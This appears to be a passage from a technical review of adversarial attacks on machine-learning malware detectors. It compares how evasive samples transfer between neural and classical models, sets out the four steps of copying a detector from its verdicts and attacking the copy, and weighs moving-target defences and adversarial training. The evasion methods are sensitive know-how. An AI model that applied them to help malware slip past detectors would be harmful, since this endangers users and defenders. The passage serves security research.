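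The example also shows why it helps an attacker to use the whole budget. A change of length 0.8 brings the surrogate's score to zero but leaves target A's score at 0.16, just above the threshold. Demontis and colleagues therefore push each sample as far past the surrogate's boundary as the budget allows.

The third factor is how much the surrogate depends on its particular training data, measured as the variance in loss (error on a sample) across surrogates trained on different draws of similar data. If the variance is high, an attack may find a weak spot that exists only because of one training set. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple during training, reduces this variance, so simple surrogates should give samples that transfer better. Regularisation also shrinks the gradient, which makes a model a harder target than a more complex version of it.

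None of this fully explains why different kinds of model end up with similar gradients. A survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), says the reasons are unknown but cites a 2019 suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but are easy to alter, and that any model trained on a dataset will learn some of them. The survey also notes that image attacks rarely transfer when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. This limitation doesn't protect a malware detector with only two labels, because the only wrong label for a malicious sample is "benign", which is the one the attacker wants.

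### Handwritten digits

The best-known comparison across kinds of model is *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow trained a neural network, logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. They then altered test images to fool each model and tried them on the other four and on a majority vote of all five.

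| Images made against | Tried on | Misclassified, % |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Linear SVM | 91.43 |
| Logistic regression | Decision tree | 87.42 |
| Logistic regression | Vote of all five models | 44.14 |
| Each of the five in turn | Decision tree | 47.20 to 89.29 |
| Each of the five in turn | Neural network | 0.82 to 38.27 |

At face value, these results support the vendors' claim. The neural network was the hardest model to fool with images made for other models, and the decision tree was the easiest. But nearest neighbour, another classical method, also resisted such images.

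But the network's range includes images made against the network itself. An attack that fools its own target at most 38% of the time is weak, so it can't transfer well. In a separate experiment, Papernot and colleagues trained five networks on different sets of 10,000 digits and allowed slightly larger changes to the images. At least 49% of the images made against one network fooled each of the others. The figures for images made against the decision tree are also hard to compare with the rest, because that attack made changes less than a tenth as large on average.

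Demontis and colleagues later ran a more careful test in which the models only had to distinguish 8s from 9s. They trained each surrogate on 5,900 images that were not used to train the target, and sent the target no queries. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each kind of model. The table gives the percentage of altered digits that each target misclassified when the changes had a Euclidean length of 2.

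| Surrogate | Linear SVM, weakly regularised | Linear SVM, strongly regularised | Network, unregularised | Network, regularised | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, weakly regularised | 27 | 11 | 12 | 12 | 49 |
| Linear SVM, strongly regularised | 80 | 70 | 68 | 59 | 56 |
| Network, unregularised | 65 | 49 | 60 | 46 | 54 |
| Network, regularised | 75 | 63 | 67 | 58 | 56 |
| None (white-box attack) | 100 | 79 | 90 | 73 | not tested |

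Samples made for the strongly regularised linear SVM fooled the unregularised target network 68% of the time, compared with 60% for samples made for a second unregularised network with the same design as the target.

The measured alignments explain this result. Two weakly regularised SVMs with the same settings, trained on different digits, had an average alignment of only 0.14. The strongly regularised SVM and the regularised network had an alignment of 0.79. How the surrogate was trained mattered more here than whether it was the same kind of model as the target.

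The random forest, by contrast, misclassified about half of the altered digits whichever surrogate the attacker used, even when the changes were half as large. Demontis and colleagues found one tree in the forest that decided between an 8 and a 9 based on whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack changes almost every pixel a little, it crosses many such thresholds by accident.

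An error rate near 50% on two equally common digits might mean that the forest classified nearly everything as an 8. If so, a malware detector with the same flaw could raise false alarms as easily as miss malware, depending on which label samples tend to get when they accidentally cross the decision boundary.

### Android apps and system calls

Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on Android malware, with linear models, nonlinear SVMs, random forests and neural networks all using the same 5,000 Drebin features. The attacker could add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malware apps, and every detector ran at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

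For every kind of surrogate, the simpler versions again gave samples that transferred better. The more closely two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the attack's changes were for the two models, with a correlation of 0.91. So the explanation seems to hold for yes-or-no features too.

The random forest was an easy target in the attack on digits but one of the hardest when the attack added only a few features. Demontis and colleagues explain that adding a few features is very unlikely to affect all the trees, whereas the attack on digits changed nearly every pixel. The forest's resistance here was to samples designed for other models. In the benchmark by Herzog and colleagues, the white-box attacker still evaded the random forest every time.

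Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack*, tested whether samples made to evade a neural surrogate also evade both kinds of detector. Their detectors read the sequence of system functions that a Windows program calls during a two-minute test run, 140 calls at a time. The surrogate was a small recurrent network (a GRU) trained on the target detector's verdicts. The attack only adds calls that do nothing, such as reading zero bytes from a file. When Rosenberg and colleagues ran the 18,000 modified programs, all still made their original calls in the original order.

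| Target | Accuracy before the attack, % | Attack success rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| GRU (same type as the surrogate) | 97.32 | 100.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM (recurrent network) | 97.90 | 93.48 |
| Convolutional network | 96.42 | 100.0 |
| Plain network | 94.70 | 95.66 |
| Random forest | 98.90 | 99.44 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 91.10 | 71.45 |
| Linear SVM | 86.18 | 70.90 |
| Logistic regression | 89.22 | 69.73 |

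Three of the four classical detectors were much harder to evade than any of the neural ones. They were also the least accurate, so part of their advantage could come from having fewer detections to lose, but some advantage remains after allowing for this. The false-positive rates were between 0.5% and 1%, and half of the test files were malicious, so the linear SVM must have caught about 73% of malware before the attack and about 21% after it. The bidirectional LSTM, the hardest neural detector to evade, fell from about 96% to about 6%.

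Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to the classical models' decision boundaries differing more from the surrogate's. This is plausible for the linear models, but it doesn't explain why the attack evaded the random forest almost every time, since a random forest is just as unlike a recurrent network. The researchers also had no classical surrogate, so they could not check whether a linear one would have done better against the linear models.

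The attack keeps adding calls until the target classifies the sample as benign, and it uses the surrogate only to choose which call to add next, so this is also not a pure test of transfer. Against the plain network, adding calls at random succeeded 50.29% of the time, so the surrogate accounts for less than half of the attack's 95.66% success rate.

A later query attack suggests that the classical detectors' advantage came more from the surrogate than from the detectors. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack Against Sequence-Based Malware Classifiers* (2018) reports success rates of about 98% when the attacker sees scores and 88% when the attacker sees only verdicts. The targets again included recurrent networks, SVMs and boosted trees. These are overall figures, but 98% would be hard to reach if the SVMs and boosted trees still caught 30% of the samples.

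### Which direction is stronger

In the 2016 digit experiment, images transferred more easily from the network to the decision tree than from classical models to the network. In the later experiment, transfer was about equal in both directions. Samples made for the two networks fooled the strongly regularised linear SVM 49% and 63% of the time, and samples made for that SVM fooled the networks 68% and 59% of the time. Rosenberg and colleagues tested only transfer from deep to classical models, which worked well against a random forest and less well against linear models.

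Results from the traffic studies conflict even in that one direction. Samples made against a neural network evaded a random forest more than 90% of the time in Hossain and Moriano's car-network test, but almost never in Zaro's. So neither direction is reliably stronger, and a deep-learning detector isn't reliably protected when the attacker has only a classical surrogate model.

### Detectors that read different inputs

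In almost all of these experiments, the surrogate and the target read the same features. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, tested what happens when they don't. They used three Windows detectors:

- MalConv, which reads raw bytes.
- A random forest on EMBER features, without those taken from the file header.
- ssdeep, a similarity hash, which divides a file into up to 64 pieces and records one character for each. Two files count as similar if their strings of characters match closely enough.

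The attack rewrites a program's instructions without changing what the program does, for example by replacing an instruction with an equivalent one or moving code to a new section. It keeps the rewrites that mislead the target detector. Salman and colleagues ran the attack against each detector in turn, then tested the altered files on all three. Each cell gives the share of malware caught before and after the attack.

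| Attack aimed at | Malware files | MalConv, % | Random forest, % | Similarity hash, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 2,765 | 80.1 → 38.2 | 77.1 → 73.8 | 100 → 97.1 |
| Random forest | 1,148 | 84.3 → 84.3 | 60.1 → 46.3 | 100 → 95.8 |
| Similarity hash | 1,889 | 80.7 → 81.0 | 84.8 → 74.8 | 100 → 16.5 |

MalConv lost about 52% of its detections to the attack aimed at it, while the random forest lost only about 4% to the same attack. The attack on the forest reduced the forest's detections by 23% and didn't reduce MalConv's. The forest also lost about 12% of its detections to the files altered to escape the similarity hash, the largest effect on a detector that wasn't the attack's target.

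Some of these figures call for caution. The similarity hash starts at 100% because its database contained the original versions of the test files, so it only had to match altered copies to their originals. The attack tool could process only 34% of the malware files when aimed at the random forest. The forest also flagged 46% of the benign files in that group even before the attack, so it is a poor stand-in for a working product.

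The MalConv figures in the same row may also contain a mistake. Across all 1,360 files in that test, malicious and benign, the counts of right and wrong answers are identical before and after the attack. But Salman and colleagues also report results for a subset of these files, those the tool could process against all three targets. In that subset, MalConv caught 75.7% of malware before the attack on the forest and 89.3% after it. Either the results for the remaining files exactly offset this rise, or someone copied the counts from before the attack into the results for after it. In both sets of results, attacking the forest did not help the malware evade MalConv.

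Taken with the experiments by Demontis and colleagues, these results suggest that shared features matter more for transfer than a shared type of model. When linear SVMs and neural networks used the same pixels, samples made on a well-chosen surrogate of one type fooled the other roughly 60% to 75% of the time. Hardly any samples transferred between a network that used bytes and a forest that used summary measurements. Similarly, almost none of the files that Bettaieb and colleagues altered to evade boosted trees evaded a network that used graphs.

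This comparison is between studies, though, and results on digits may not hold for malware. MalConv and the random forest differ in both input and model type. A cleaner experiment would give two random forests different inputs and test whether samples still transferred between them.

McFadden and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test with deep-learning and classical models as both surrogates and targets, using the Android attacker Replicant. Its average success rate fell only from about 97% to 73% when the surrogate no longer shared the target's model type, features and training period. Different features therefore hindered transfer much less than in the Windows study.

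One likely reason is that the Android feature lists overlap in what they measure, so one piece of transplanted code changes several of them at once. Replicant could also try each app on the target repeatedly, while Salman and colleagues tried each file only once. A company that wants its detectors to fail on different samples would therefore do better to train them on different parts of a file than to train a linear model and a neural network on the same feature list.

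### Knowing the model and knowing the data

Attackers may also have only partial knowledge of a target. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) compared three attackers on detectors that monitor a car's internal network. The white-box attacker had the model and its training data. The second had only the training data and trained a surrogate model on it. The third had neither and trained a surrogate on separate data, as if recorded from a similar car.

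The white-box attacker reduced the detectors' performance by up to 60%, the attacker with only the training data by up to 39%, and the attacker with neither the model nor the data by up to 43%. These are the worst cases across several detectors and two datasets, so the difference between 39% and 43% doesn't mean that having the training data made the attack less effective. But the training data evidently helped the attacker little, while having the exact model made a large difference.

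Demontis and colleagues found something similar on digits. When they cut the surrogate's training data to a fifth, samples made on the strongly regularised linear SVM still fooled the two networks 63% and 55% of the time, down from 68% and 59%. A modest sample of similar data seems enough to find roughly the right direction for an attack, and more data improves it only slightly. The rest of the white-box attacker's advantage comes from following the target's own gradient. This is a reason to keep a detector's weights secret, but Chrome could not do so for its phishing filters because they run on the user's computer.

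The type of surrogate also mattered in the car study, but the advantage did not come from matching the target's type. Some of the detectors were autoencoders, networks that compress recent messages and flag traffic they reconstruct badly. Others predicted the next message and flagged large errors. Longari and colleagues found that the autoencoders were harder to evade but the predictors were more effective surrogates. The changes made by the two attackers without the model sometimes raised the detection rate, as with target C in the two-feature example. An attacker who cannot query the target has no way to notice this before sending the messages.

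## Model-replacement attacks: copying a detector and attacking the copy

In most of the transfer experiments, the attacker trained a surrogate on data similar to the target's. An attacker who can submit samples to the target can instead train the surrogate on the target's own answers. This is a model-replacement attack, also known as model extraction or model stealing. It takes four steps:

1. The attacker submits malicious and benign samples to the target and records its verdicts.
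2. The attacker trains a copy on those samples, using the verdicts as labels, so the copy learns the target's mistakes as well.
3. The attacker alters malware until the copy classes it as benign. None of these attempts reach the target, and the copy gives scores even if the target gives only verdicts.
4. The attacker tries the altered malware on the target.

"Model replacement" also refers to an unrelated poisoning attack on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model together. In that attack, one participant sends an update designed to overwrite the shared model.

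Learned features that are hard to guess don't prevent copying, because the attacker only needs a copy that classifies inputs similarly. Deep learning could still help the defender if neural networks were harder to copy than classical classifiers, or if attacks on their copies rarely worked on the originals.

### Agreement is not evasion

Researchers usually judge a copy by its agreement with the target, which is the share of ordinary test samples that both classify the same way. A copy with high agreement can still be useless for evasion, because altered samples may be unlike anything in the test set.

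In this invented example, the target detector scores a program by counting its suspicious calls and subtracting 0.1 for each passage of benign text. It flags any program that scores 3 or more. The attacker has 100 malicious programs, each with five suspicious calls and no benign text, and can add 30 benign passages to each. The table shows how useful two different copies of the detector would be to this attacker.

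| Copy | Agreement with the target | Copy's score after adding 30 passages | Programs that evade the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts suspicious calls only, flags 3 or more | 99% | 5, still malicious | None, because the attacker sees no benefit in adding text |
| Uses the target's formula, but flags only 4 or more | 92% | 2, benign | All 100 |

One copy ignores text altogether, but this barely lowers its agreement with the target because few ordinary programs contain enough benign text to change the target's verdict. The other copy gets many borderline programs wrong but shares the target's weakness to benign text.

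### Copying trees and networks with the same number of queries

In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) copied three published Windows detectors. Ember2018 uses boosted trees trained on the EMBER collection. Sorel-LGB (boosted trees) and Sorel-FFNN (a plain neural network) were both trained on Sorel20m, a collection of 20 million files. All three use the same EMBER features. The Sorel pair therefore comes close to the comparison the other Windows studies lacked, although the false-positive rates differ (0.2% for the trees and 0.6% for the network).

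The attacker knew the features but saw only verdicts, and could submit up to 25,000 files to each target. After starting with a random batch, the attacker picked further files in ten rounds, mostly those about which the current copy was least certain. This worked better than picking files at random. Rigaki and Garcia tried four kinds of copy:

- Boosted trees.
- A plain network with four layers.
- FFNN-TL, the same network trained on a second labelled collection as well, which the attacker never submits to the target.
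- dualFFNN, the same network with each file's true label as an extra input, supplied again just before the output.

The table gives the best agreement each kind of copy reached. The last row involves no copy and shows how often the target's verdict matched the true label.

| Copy | Ember2018 (trees), % | Sorel-LGB (trees), % | Sorel-FFNN (neural), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 97.3 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
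| Plain network | 90.2 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| FFNN-TL | 93.4 | 97.3 | 98.4 |
| dualFFNN | 97.8 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| True labels | 96.5 | 98.9 | 98.7 |

The type of target made little difference to how closely the copies matched it. Boosted trees and dualFFNN matched Sorel-LGB slightly better, while the other two networks matched Sorel-FFNN slightly better, and no gap was much over one percentage point. The gap between the two tree-based targets was much larger. The plain network agreed with one 90.2% of the time and with the other 97.7%.

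The attacker didn't need to match the target's type either. Boosted trees copied the neural target better than a plain network did.

The 99% agreement figures overstate how well the attacks copied the detector. Sorel-LGB classifies 98.9% of the test files correctly, so the true labels alone would match its output 98.9% of the time. The dualFFNN copy, which receives those labels, reaches 99.1%, so it learned only a small part of what distinguishes Sorel-LGB from a perfect detector.

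Another experiment gives better evidence that copying works. Rigaki and Garcia attacked the two Sorel detectors using EMBER files, on which both detectors do much worse. Sorel-LGB classified 91.2% of these test files correctly and Sorel-FFNN 90.5%, yet the best copies agreed with them 96.3% and 96.5% of the time, so the copies must have learned many of the detectors' mistakes. All four kinds of copy matched the neural network slightly more often than they matched the trees, by up to 1.1 percentage points, so the network was no harder to copy.

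### From the copy to the target

Rigaki and Garcia then used two tools, MAB-Malware and GAMMA, to alter real malware files so they would evade the copies. MAB-Malware had also evaded boosted trees in the other Windows studies. GAMMA adds sections of benign programs to the malware, using a genetic search to choose them.

Files made with the dualFFNN copies evaded the two tree-based targets 35% to 70% of the time across both tools, and those made with FFNN-TL did so 35% to 50% of the time. Sorel-FFNN was harder to evade, and few of the files that MAB-Malware produced got past it, even when the copy's predictions matched its own almost perfectly. Rigaki and Garcia suggest that a neural network's decision boundary may be more complex and so harder for a copy to learn.

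This is some of the better evidence for the vendors' claim, because the two Sorel detectors share their features and training data and were tested on the same malware. But Sorel-FFNN's higher false-positive rate should make it somewhat harder to evade, and the comparison includes only one trained detector of each type. Neither tool used the gradients of the neural copies, though Rigaki and Garcia think doing so could produce better attacks.

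A 2021 Kaspersky experiment did use gradients. The company built a neural network similar to the one in its product and trained it on about 300 million Windows files. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the network caught about 60% of malware. A white-box attack that added sections to the malware files then removed 89% of those detections.

Kaspersky next trained copies with different numbers and sizes of layers on files that the original network had not seen. Some copies were trained on the network's verdicts and others on the verdicts of the full antivirus product. Attacks developed on the copies needed more steps than the white-box attack but worked about as well against the original, and some worked better. A copy can't contain more information about a network than the network itself does, so the white-box attack must have missed some possible evasions.

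These results make it doubtful that Sorel-FFNN would have resisted a gradient attack on its copies, but they don't settle the question because Kaspersky altered the features rather than real files and did not attack a tree ensemble. An attacker may not need a copy if the detector runs on the user's computer. Researchers at the company Skylight, for example, extracted the model from Cylance's antivirus product.

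### Copies of antivirus products

Rigaki and Garcia also copied four leading antivirus products for home users. All four vendors say they use machine learning, but their products also contain signatures and other checks, and the types of model are unknown. The experiment therefore can't show whether trees or networks are easier to copy, but it does test whether a copy that agrees closely with a product helps attackers evade that product.

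With 4,000 queries per product, the plain network reached at most 83% agreement. FFNN-TL reached 97% to 99% because it had extra labelled data. The table shows the results when GAMMA altered malware to evade the FFNN-TL copies. Rigaki and Garcia first kept the products offline and later let them connect to the internet.

| Product | Agreement, % | Malware caught offline, before → after, % | Malware caught online, before → after, % |
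|---|---|---|---|
| AV1 | 97.4 | 89.0 → 56.2 | 88.9 → 58.2 |
| AV2 | 99.0 | 100 → 98.8 | 100 → 97.8 |
| AV3 | 98.6 | 77.1 → 47.7 | 99.3 → 82.1 |
| AV4 | 96.9 | 82.5 → 76.6 | 99.9 → 99.9 |

AV2, the product with the most faithful copy, was the hardest to evade offline. The offline attack success rates were about 37% for AV1, 1% for AV2, 38% for AV3 and 7% for AV4. The paper reports a higher figure for AV1 and AV3, more than 40% evasion, because it includes malware that the products had already missed. MAB-Malware did worse than GAMMA and reduced no product's detections by more than about 12%.

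More accurate copies hardly improved the attacks on these products. The plain network's best agreement with AV1 was only 79%, yet files made with it lowered AV1's detection rate to 57.5%, almost as far as files made with FFNN-TL did. Published detectors that had not been trained on the products' verdicts were about as useful as the copies, so an attacker would have gained little from the 4,000 queries in this experiment.

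Attacking the products directly led to more evasions but took much longer. Rigaki and Garcia stopped one such attack after 24 hours. They still recommend copying, because an attacker can quickly test thousands of files on a copy without alerting the vendor, and can update the copy as malware changes.

### A linear copy against nine Android detectors

In *ShadowDroid*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a linear support vector machine to copy nine Android detectors, four of them neural. They trained each copy on 1,000 apps labelled by the detector it copied. The copies used only permissions and calls to system functions as features, because these are the most common features in published detectors.

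The ShadowDroid attack adds the permissions and calls that most lower the copy's score, placing the calls in code that never runs. It then submits the app to the target. If the target still flags the app, the attack adds more and resubmits it, for up to 100 rounds. The table gives the share of 1,000 malicious apps that evaded each detector.

| Target | Model | Main features | Success, % | Average rounds |
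|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Linear support vector machine | Permissions, calls and other strings | 100 | 9.5 |
| MalDozer | Convolutional network | Sequence of calls | 100 | 7.8 |
| API-CNN | Convolutional network | Sequence of calls | 100 | 2.5 |
| Code2Pic | Convolutional network | Program code, converted to an image | 100 | 2.5 |
| DroidEvolver | Vote of five continually updated models | Calls | 47.2 | 47.1 |
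| MaMaDroid | Random forest | Map of which functions call which | 0 | – |
| Adagio | Support vector machine | Map of which functions call which | 0 | – |
| Opcode-CNN | Convolutional network | Sequence of machine instructions | 0 | – |
| CSBD | Random forest | Possible paths through the code | 0 | – |

A linear copy was thus enough to evade three of the four neural detectors every time. Attacks on all three succeeded faster than attacks on Drebin, the target most like the copy. One convolutional network and one support vector machine resisted every attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the outcome depended mainly on the features, a conclusion that fits these results much better than any explanation based on the type of model.

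The four detectors with zeros are not necessarily safe. MaMaDroid, for instance, maps only code reachable from an app's main components, so the added calls never appeared in its features. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that evaded MaMaDroid with changes designed for it.

It is also unclear how much the copies contributed to ShadowDroid's successes, because the attack checked each app against the real target after every round, and Zhang and colleagues report no control that added calls at random. In the attack by Rosenberg and colleagues on Windows call sequences, random additions alone succeeded about half the time against a plain network.

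### Scores in email headers

A detector's output can also leak by accident. Will Pearce and Nick Landers presented an attack on the email filter of the security company Proofpoint at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), they describe their code as stealing scored datasets and creating "a copy-cat model for abuse".

The filter's scores appeared in the headers of emails it had processed, according to *CVE-2019-20634*, MITRE's official record of the vulnerability. Anyone who collected enough scores could build a copy of the filter and use it to write emails that receive better scores. The scores gave the attacker more information than the Windows and Android attackers got from verdicts alone.

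Accounts differ on how serious this was. According to the vulnerability database AVID (2023), the researchers used what they learned from the copy to bypass the live system. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint says that the copied score is an intermediate one that does not directly decide whether the filter blocks an email, and that most customers also use a newer engine that adapts to each recipient.

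Proofpoint does not dispute that someone could copy the score. It advised customers to reject mail to non-existent addresses so that attackers could no longer read scores in bounced messages. It also let customers remove the score headers. It does not say whether the filter was a classical or deep-learning model.

### Defences that switch between models

If an attacker can copy a fixed detector, a defender might try to keep changing it. This is the idea behind moving-target defences, which hold several models and vary which of them answers, or replace them from time to time. Rashid and Such, in the 2025 version of *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested four:

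- DeepMTD takes a vote among slightly altered versions of one neural network.
- Morphence also makes altered versions of one model, uses the most confident one, and replaces them after a set number of queries.
- MTDeep uses game theory to choose which model answers.
- StratDef chooses among models that its designers made as different from one another as possible.

The attacker saw only verdicts and did not know that the target was a moving-target defence. After submitting up to about 1,500 samples, the attacker trained four copies on the verdicts: a decision tree, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. The attacker then altered malware and submitted only samples that evaded at least three of the four.

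On two Android datasets, this method got more than 65% of the submitted samples past most defences, compared with about 50% for older methods that used only neural copies. The highest evasion rate was 96%. On a Windows dataset, where the attacker could only add features, the highest rate rose from about 10% to 42%. The reported improvement from the new strategies is over 50% in the abstract but "up to 50%" in the list of contributions.

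These figures overstate the gain. Rashid and Such divide the number of successful samples by the number that evaded the copies, so samples that the attacker discarded don't count as failures. A stricter check on the copies can therefore raise the rate without getting any more malware past the detector. The experiments also altered lists of features, and nobody ran the modified programs.

DeepMTD and MTDeep did especially badly because they hardly switched between models. MTDeep settled on one model and used it every time. StratDef did much better, and on one of the Android datasets fewer than 1% of the samples made by attacking copies evaded it. Direct attacks, which used no copies and at most 500 queries per sample, were harder to stop. Averaged across the four moving-target defences and three fixed ones, they succeeded 72% and 90% of the time on the two Android datasets and 69% of the time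 on the Windows one.

Keeping the type of model secret therefore offers little protection. Boosted trees can copy a neural network, a linear copy can be enough to evade a neural network, and an attacker who doesn't know the model type can train several kinds of copy. Rashid and Such recommend mixing model types within a defence, since an evasive sample is less likely to work on all of them. StratDef's results are encouraging, but StratDef also switches between models more effectively than DeepMTD and MTDeep, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from mixing types.

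ShadowDroid's results, like those of the transfer experiments, suggest that mixing features might help more than mixing models. Rashid and Such's experiments can't test this, because all the models within each defence use the same features.

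## Whether hardening changes the comparison

Most of the detectors compared so far had no special defence against evasion, so a supporter of deep learning could accept those results and still argue that networks are easier to harden. A network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce errors, and the same procedure works on samples altered to evade detection.

### Training against the worst case

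In its full form, adversarial training puts one optimisation problem inside another. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, write the objective essentially as follows:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *x*′ in *N*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x*′, *y*) ]

- *x* is the list of features of a training sample, and *y* is its true label.
- *N*(*x*) is the set of altered versions that the attacker may use, such as all those that differ from *x* in at most ε features.
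- *L* is the loss, which is high when a detector with weights *θ* confidently gives *x*′ the wrong label.
- The inner maximum picks the altered version with the highest loss.
- E averages that loss over the training data, and the outer minimum looks for the weights that make the average as low as possible.

Training alternates between attacking the current detector and adjusting its weights. If the attack is weak, the detector never trains on the versions of each sample that are hardest to detect. A simpler method, adversarial retraining, adds attacked samples generated beforehand to the training data.

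The inner step is slow for malware because the altered samples should correspond to working programs. Bostani and colleagues needed at most 0.09 seconds to alter a list of features, but over 200 seconds to alter a real Android app. Working out the effect of each code change in advance cut the time per app to about a second, but a single pass through the training data could still take 15 hours. In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues found that adversarial training didn't work without modification for a model in a commercial antivirus product, and used reinforcement learning to harden it.

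The objective does not require a neural network. The inner step even has an exact solution for a linear model, because an attacker who may add *k* features does best by adding the *k* missing features with the most negative weights. Gradient descent can then adjust the weights, as it does in a network.

Tree ensembles need a different procedure. The inner step can use the exact or approximate searches for evasive samples that Kantchelian and colleagues developed. Their method, adversarial boosting, adds the evasive samples to the training set each time the ensemble gains a tree. On handwritten digits, it hardened boosted trees without reducing their accuracy.

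In 2019, Hongge Chen and colleagues trained decision trees by choosing each split according to how it would perform in the worst case. As a simplified example, suppose three malicious programs have the values 6, 6 and 8 on some feature, three benign ones have 1, 2 and 5, and an attacker can lower a malicious program's value by 1. An ordinary tree would split at 5.5 and make no mistakes on the original programs, but the attacker could get two malicious programs past it by lowering their values from 6 to 5. A split at 3 wrongly flags one benign program but lets no malware through. Robust training would use this split because it makes one mistake in the worst case instead of two. Chen and colleagues' method lets samples of either class move, and it approximates the worst case because trying every combination of moves would take too long.

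### Networks, a linear model and a single tree

Bostani and colleagues trained a neural network, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a single decision tree against the same attacks. They used two collections of Android apps and two feature lists, the long, sparse Drebin list and a much shorter one from RAMDA. Most of the training used PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps, or JSMA, which picks the most influential features and usually produces less confident mistakes.

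They then attacked 1,000 detected malware apps with EvadeDroid and with the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. Each attack could change only as many features as the one used in training. The results therefore don't show how the detectors would fare against an attacker who makes more changes.

On the Drebin features, hardening did not lower the network's F1 on ordinary apps, which was 88.9 before and 89.7 after training against PGD with up to 50 changes. The SVM's F1 fell from 86.1 to 72.6 after training with up to 100 changes, and the tree's fell from 81.4 to 79.4 with up to 70. Bostani and colleagues recommend deep models for this reason.

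One explanation is that a linear model has only one weight for each feature, so if training reduces a benign feature's influence, it does so in every app. A network can discount the feature in apps whose other features look suspicious and still count it in the rest. Bostani and colleagues also suggest that training a linear model on new attacks can undo earlier corrections.

But the hardened network wasn't always the hardest to evade. The next table shows how much of the altered malware each detector caught under the white-box attack, with the short feature list and PGD training.

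| Detector | Up to 50 changes, % | Up to 55 changes, % | Up to 60 changes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55.7 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Linear SVM | 74.6 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| Decision tree | 58.1 | 18.8 | 49.2 |

The SVM leads the network by 17 to 20 points. However, its F1 on ordinary apps fell from 71.3 before hardening to about 51 after training with similar budgets, while the network's fell only from 82.8 to 81.7. If the SVM lost F1 by flagging more benign apps, that may also explain part of its robustness. A comparison at the same false-positive rate would have shown how much.

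The decision tree's drop to 18.8% may be due to chance. It is hard to see why allowing five more changes in training would cause the drop and allowing another five would mostly reverse it. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seeds instead of repeating each experiment, so their figures don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

The benefit of hardening also depended heavily on the attack used in training. On the Drebin features, training the network against the white-box attack raised its detection of apps altered by that attack by 63.6 points, but raised its detection of apps altered by EvadeDroid by only 0.3. Training against JSMA, which ignores whether an app could contain the chosen features, raised detection by 59.3 and 48.4 points, respectively. Training against realistic attacks therefore did not always improve detection more, although it reduced the SVM's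 and the tree's performance on ordinary apps less.

Hardening can reduce networks' performance on ordinary files too. According to Bostani and colleagues, Keane Lucas and colleagues (2023) made attacks on real Windows programs fast enough to use in training networks that read raw bytes. Training these networks on unrealistic attacks gave them reasonable robustness but made them significantly worse on ordinary files.

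Hardening also tended to work better with the short feature list. To compare detectors that start from different levels, Bostani and colleagues divide the improvement by the most it could have been:

relative robustness = 100 × (*R*ₕ − *R*ᵥ) / (100 − *R*ᵥ)

Here *R*ᵥ is the percentage of attacked malware that the ordinary detector catches, and *R*ₕ is the percentage that the hardened one catches. A rise from 40% to 70% gives a relative robustness of 50%. Of 20 networks trained against JSMA with different budgets, 12 exceeded 50% with the Drebin features and 17 did with the short list. This is further evidence against the argument that more dimensions protect a detector.

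### Hardened detectors under new attacks

A hardened detector may do well in a test only because the attack was poor. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) tested this with white-box attacks in feature space on eight Android detectors: an ordinary neural network and seven with published defences.

One weakness of earlier tests was how they rounded the output of gradient attacks. These attacks produce fractions, but an app either has a feature or doesn't. If an attack evades the detector by raising four missing features to 0.4 each, rounding at 0.5 turns all four back to 0. This undoes the attack and makes the detector look robust.

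Jafari and Shameli-Sendi developed a better way to round attack results. Against the ordinary network, it raised the success rate of an existing attack, CW, from 49.45% with the next-best rounding method to 100%. Against PAD-SMA, the most robust of the eight detectors, the rate rose from 8.25% to 36.82%. The detectors were the same in both tests, so the earlier success rates were low partly because of poor rounding.

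They then built a new attack, σ-binary, specifically for yes-or-no features.

| Detector | Success with few changes, % | Success with no limit, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | over 90 with fewer than 10 | 100 |
| Four networks with a second model that looks for attacks | over 90 with fewer than 10 | 100 |
| AT-rFGSM (adversarial training) | lower than for the ordinary network | 99.45 |
| AT-MaxMA (adversarial training) | lower than for the ordinary network | 96.62 |
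| PAD-SMA (adversarial training and a second model) | 36.34 with fewer than 10, 89.79 with up to 50 | 94.56 |

The networks in the second row (KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN) each have a second model. The attacker knew about these second models and looked for changes that would evade both the network and its second model. All four failed completely with 20 changes, so the second models offered little protection against such an attacker.

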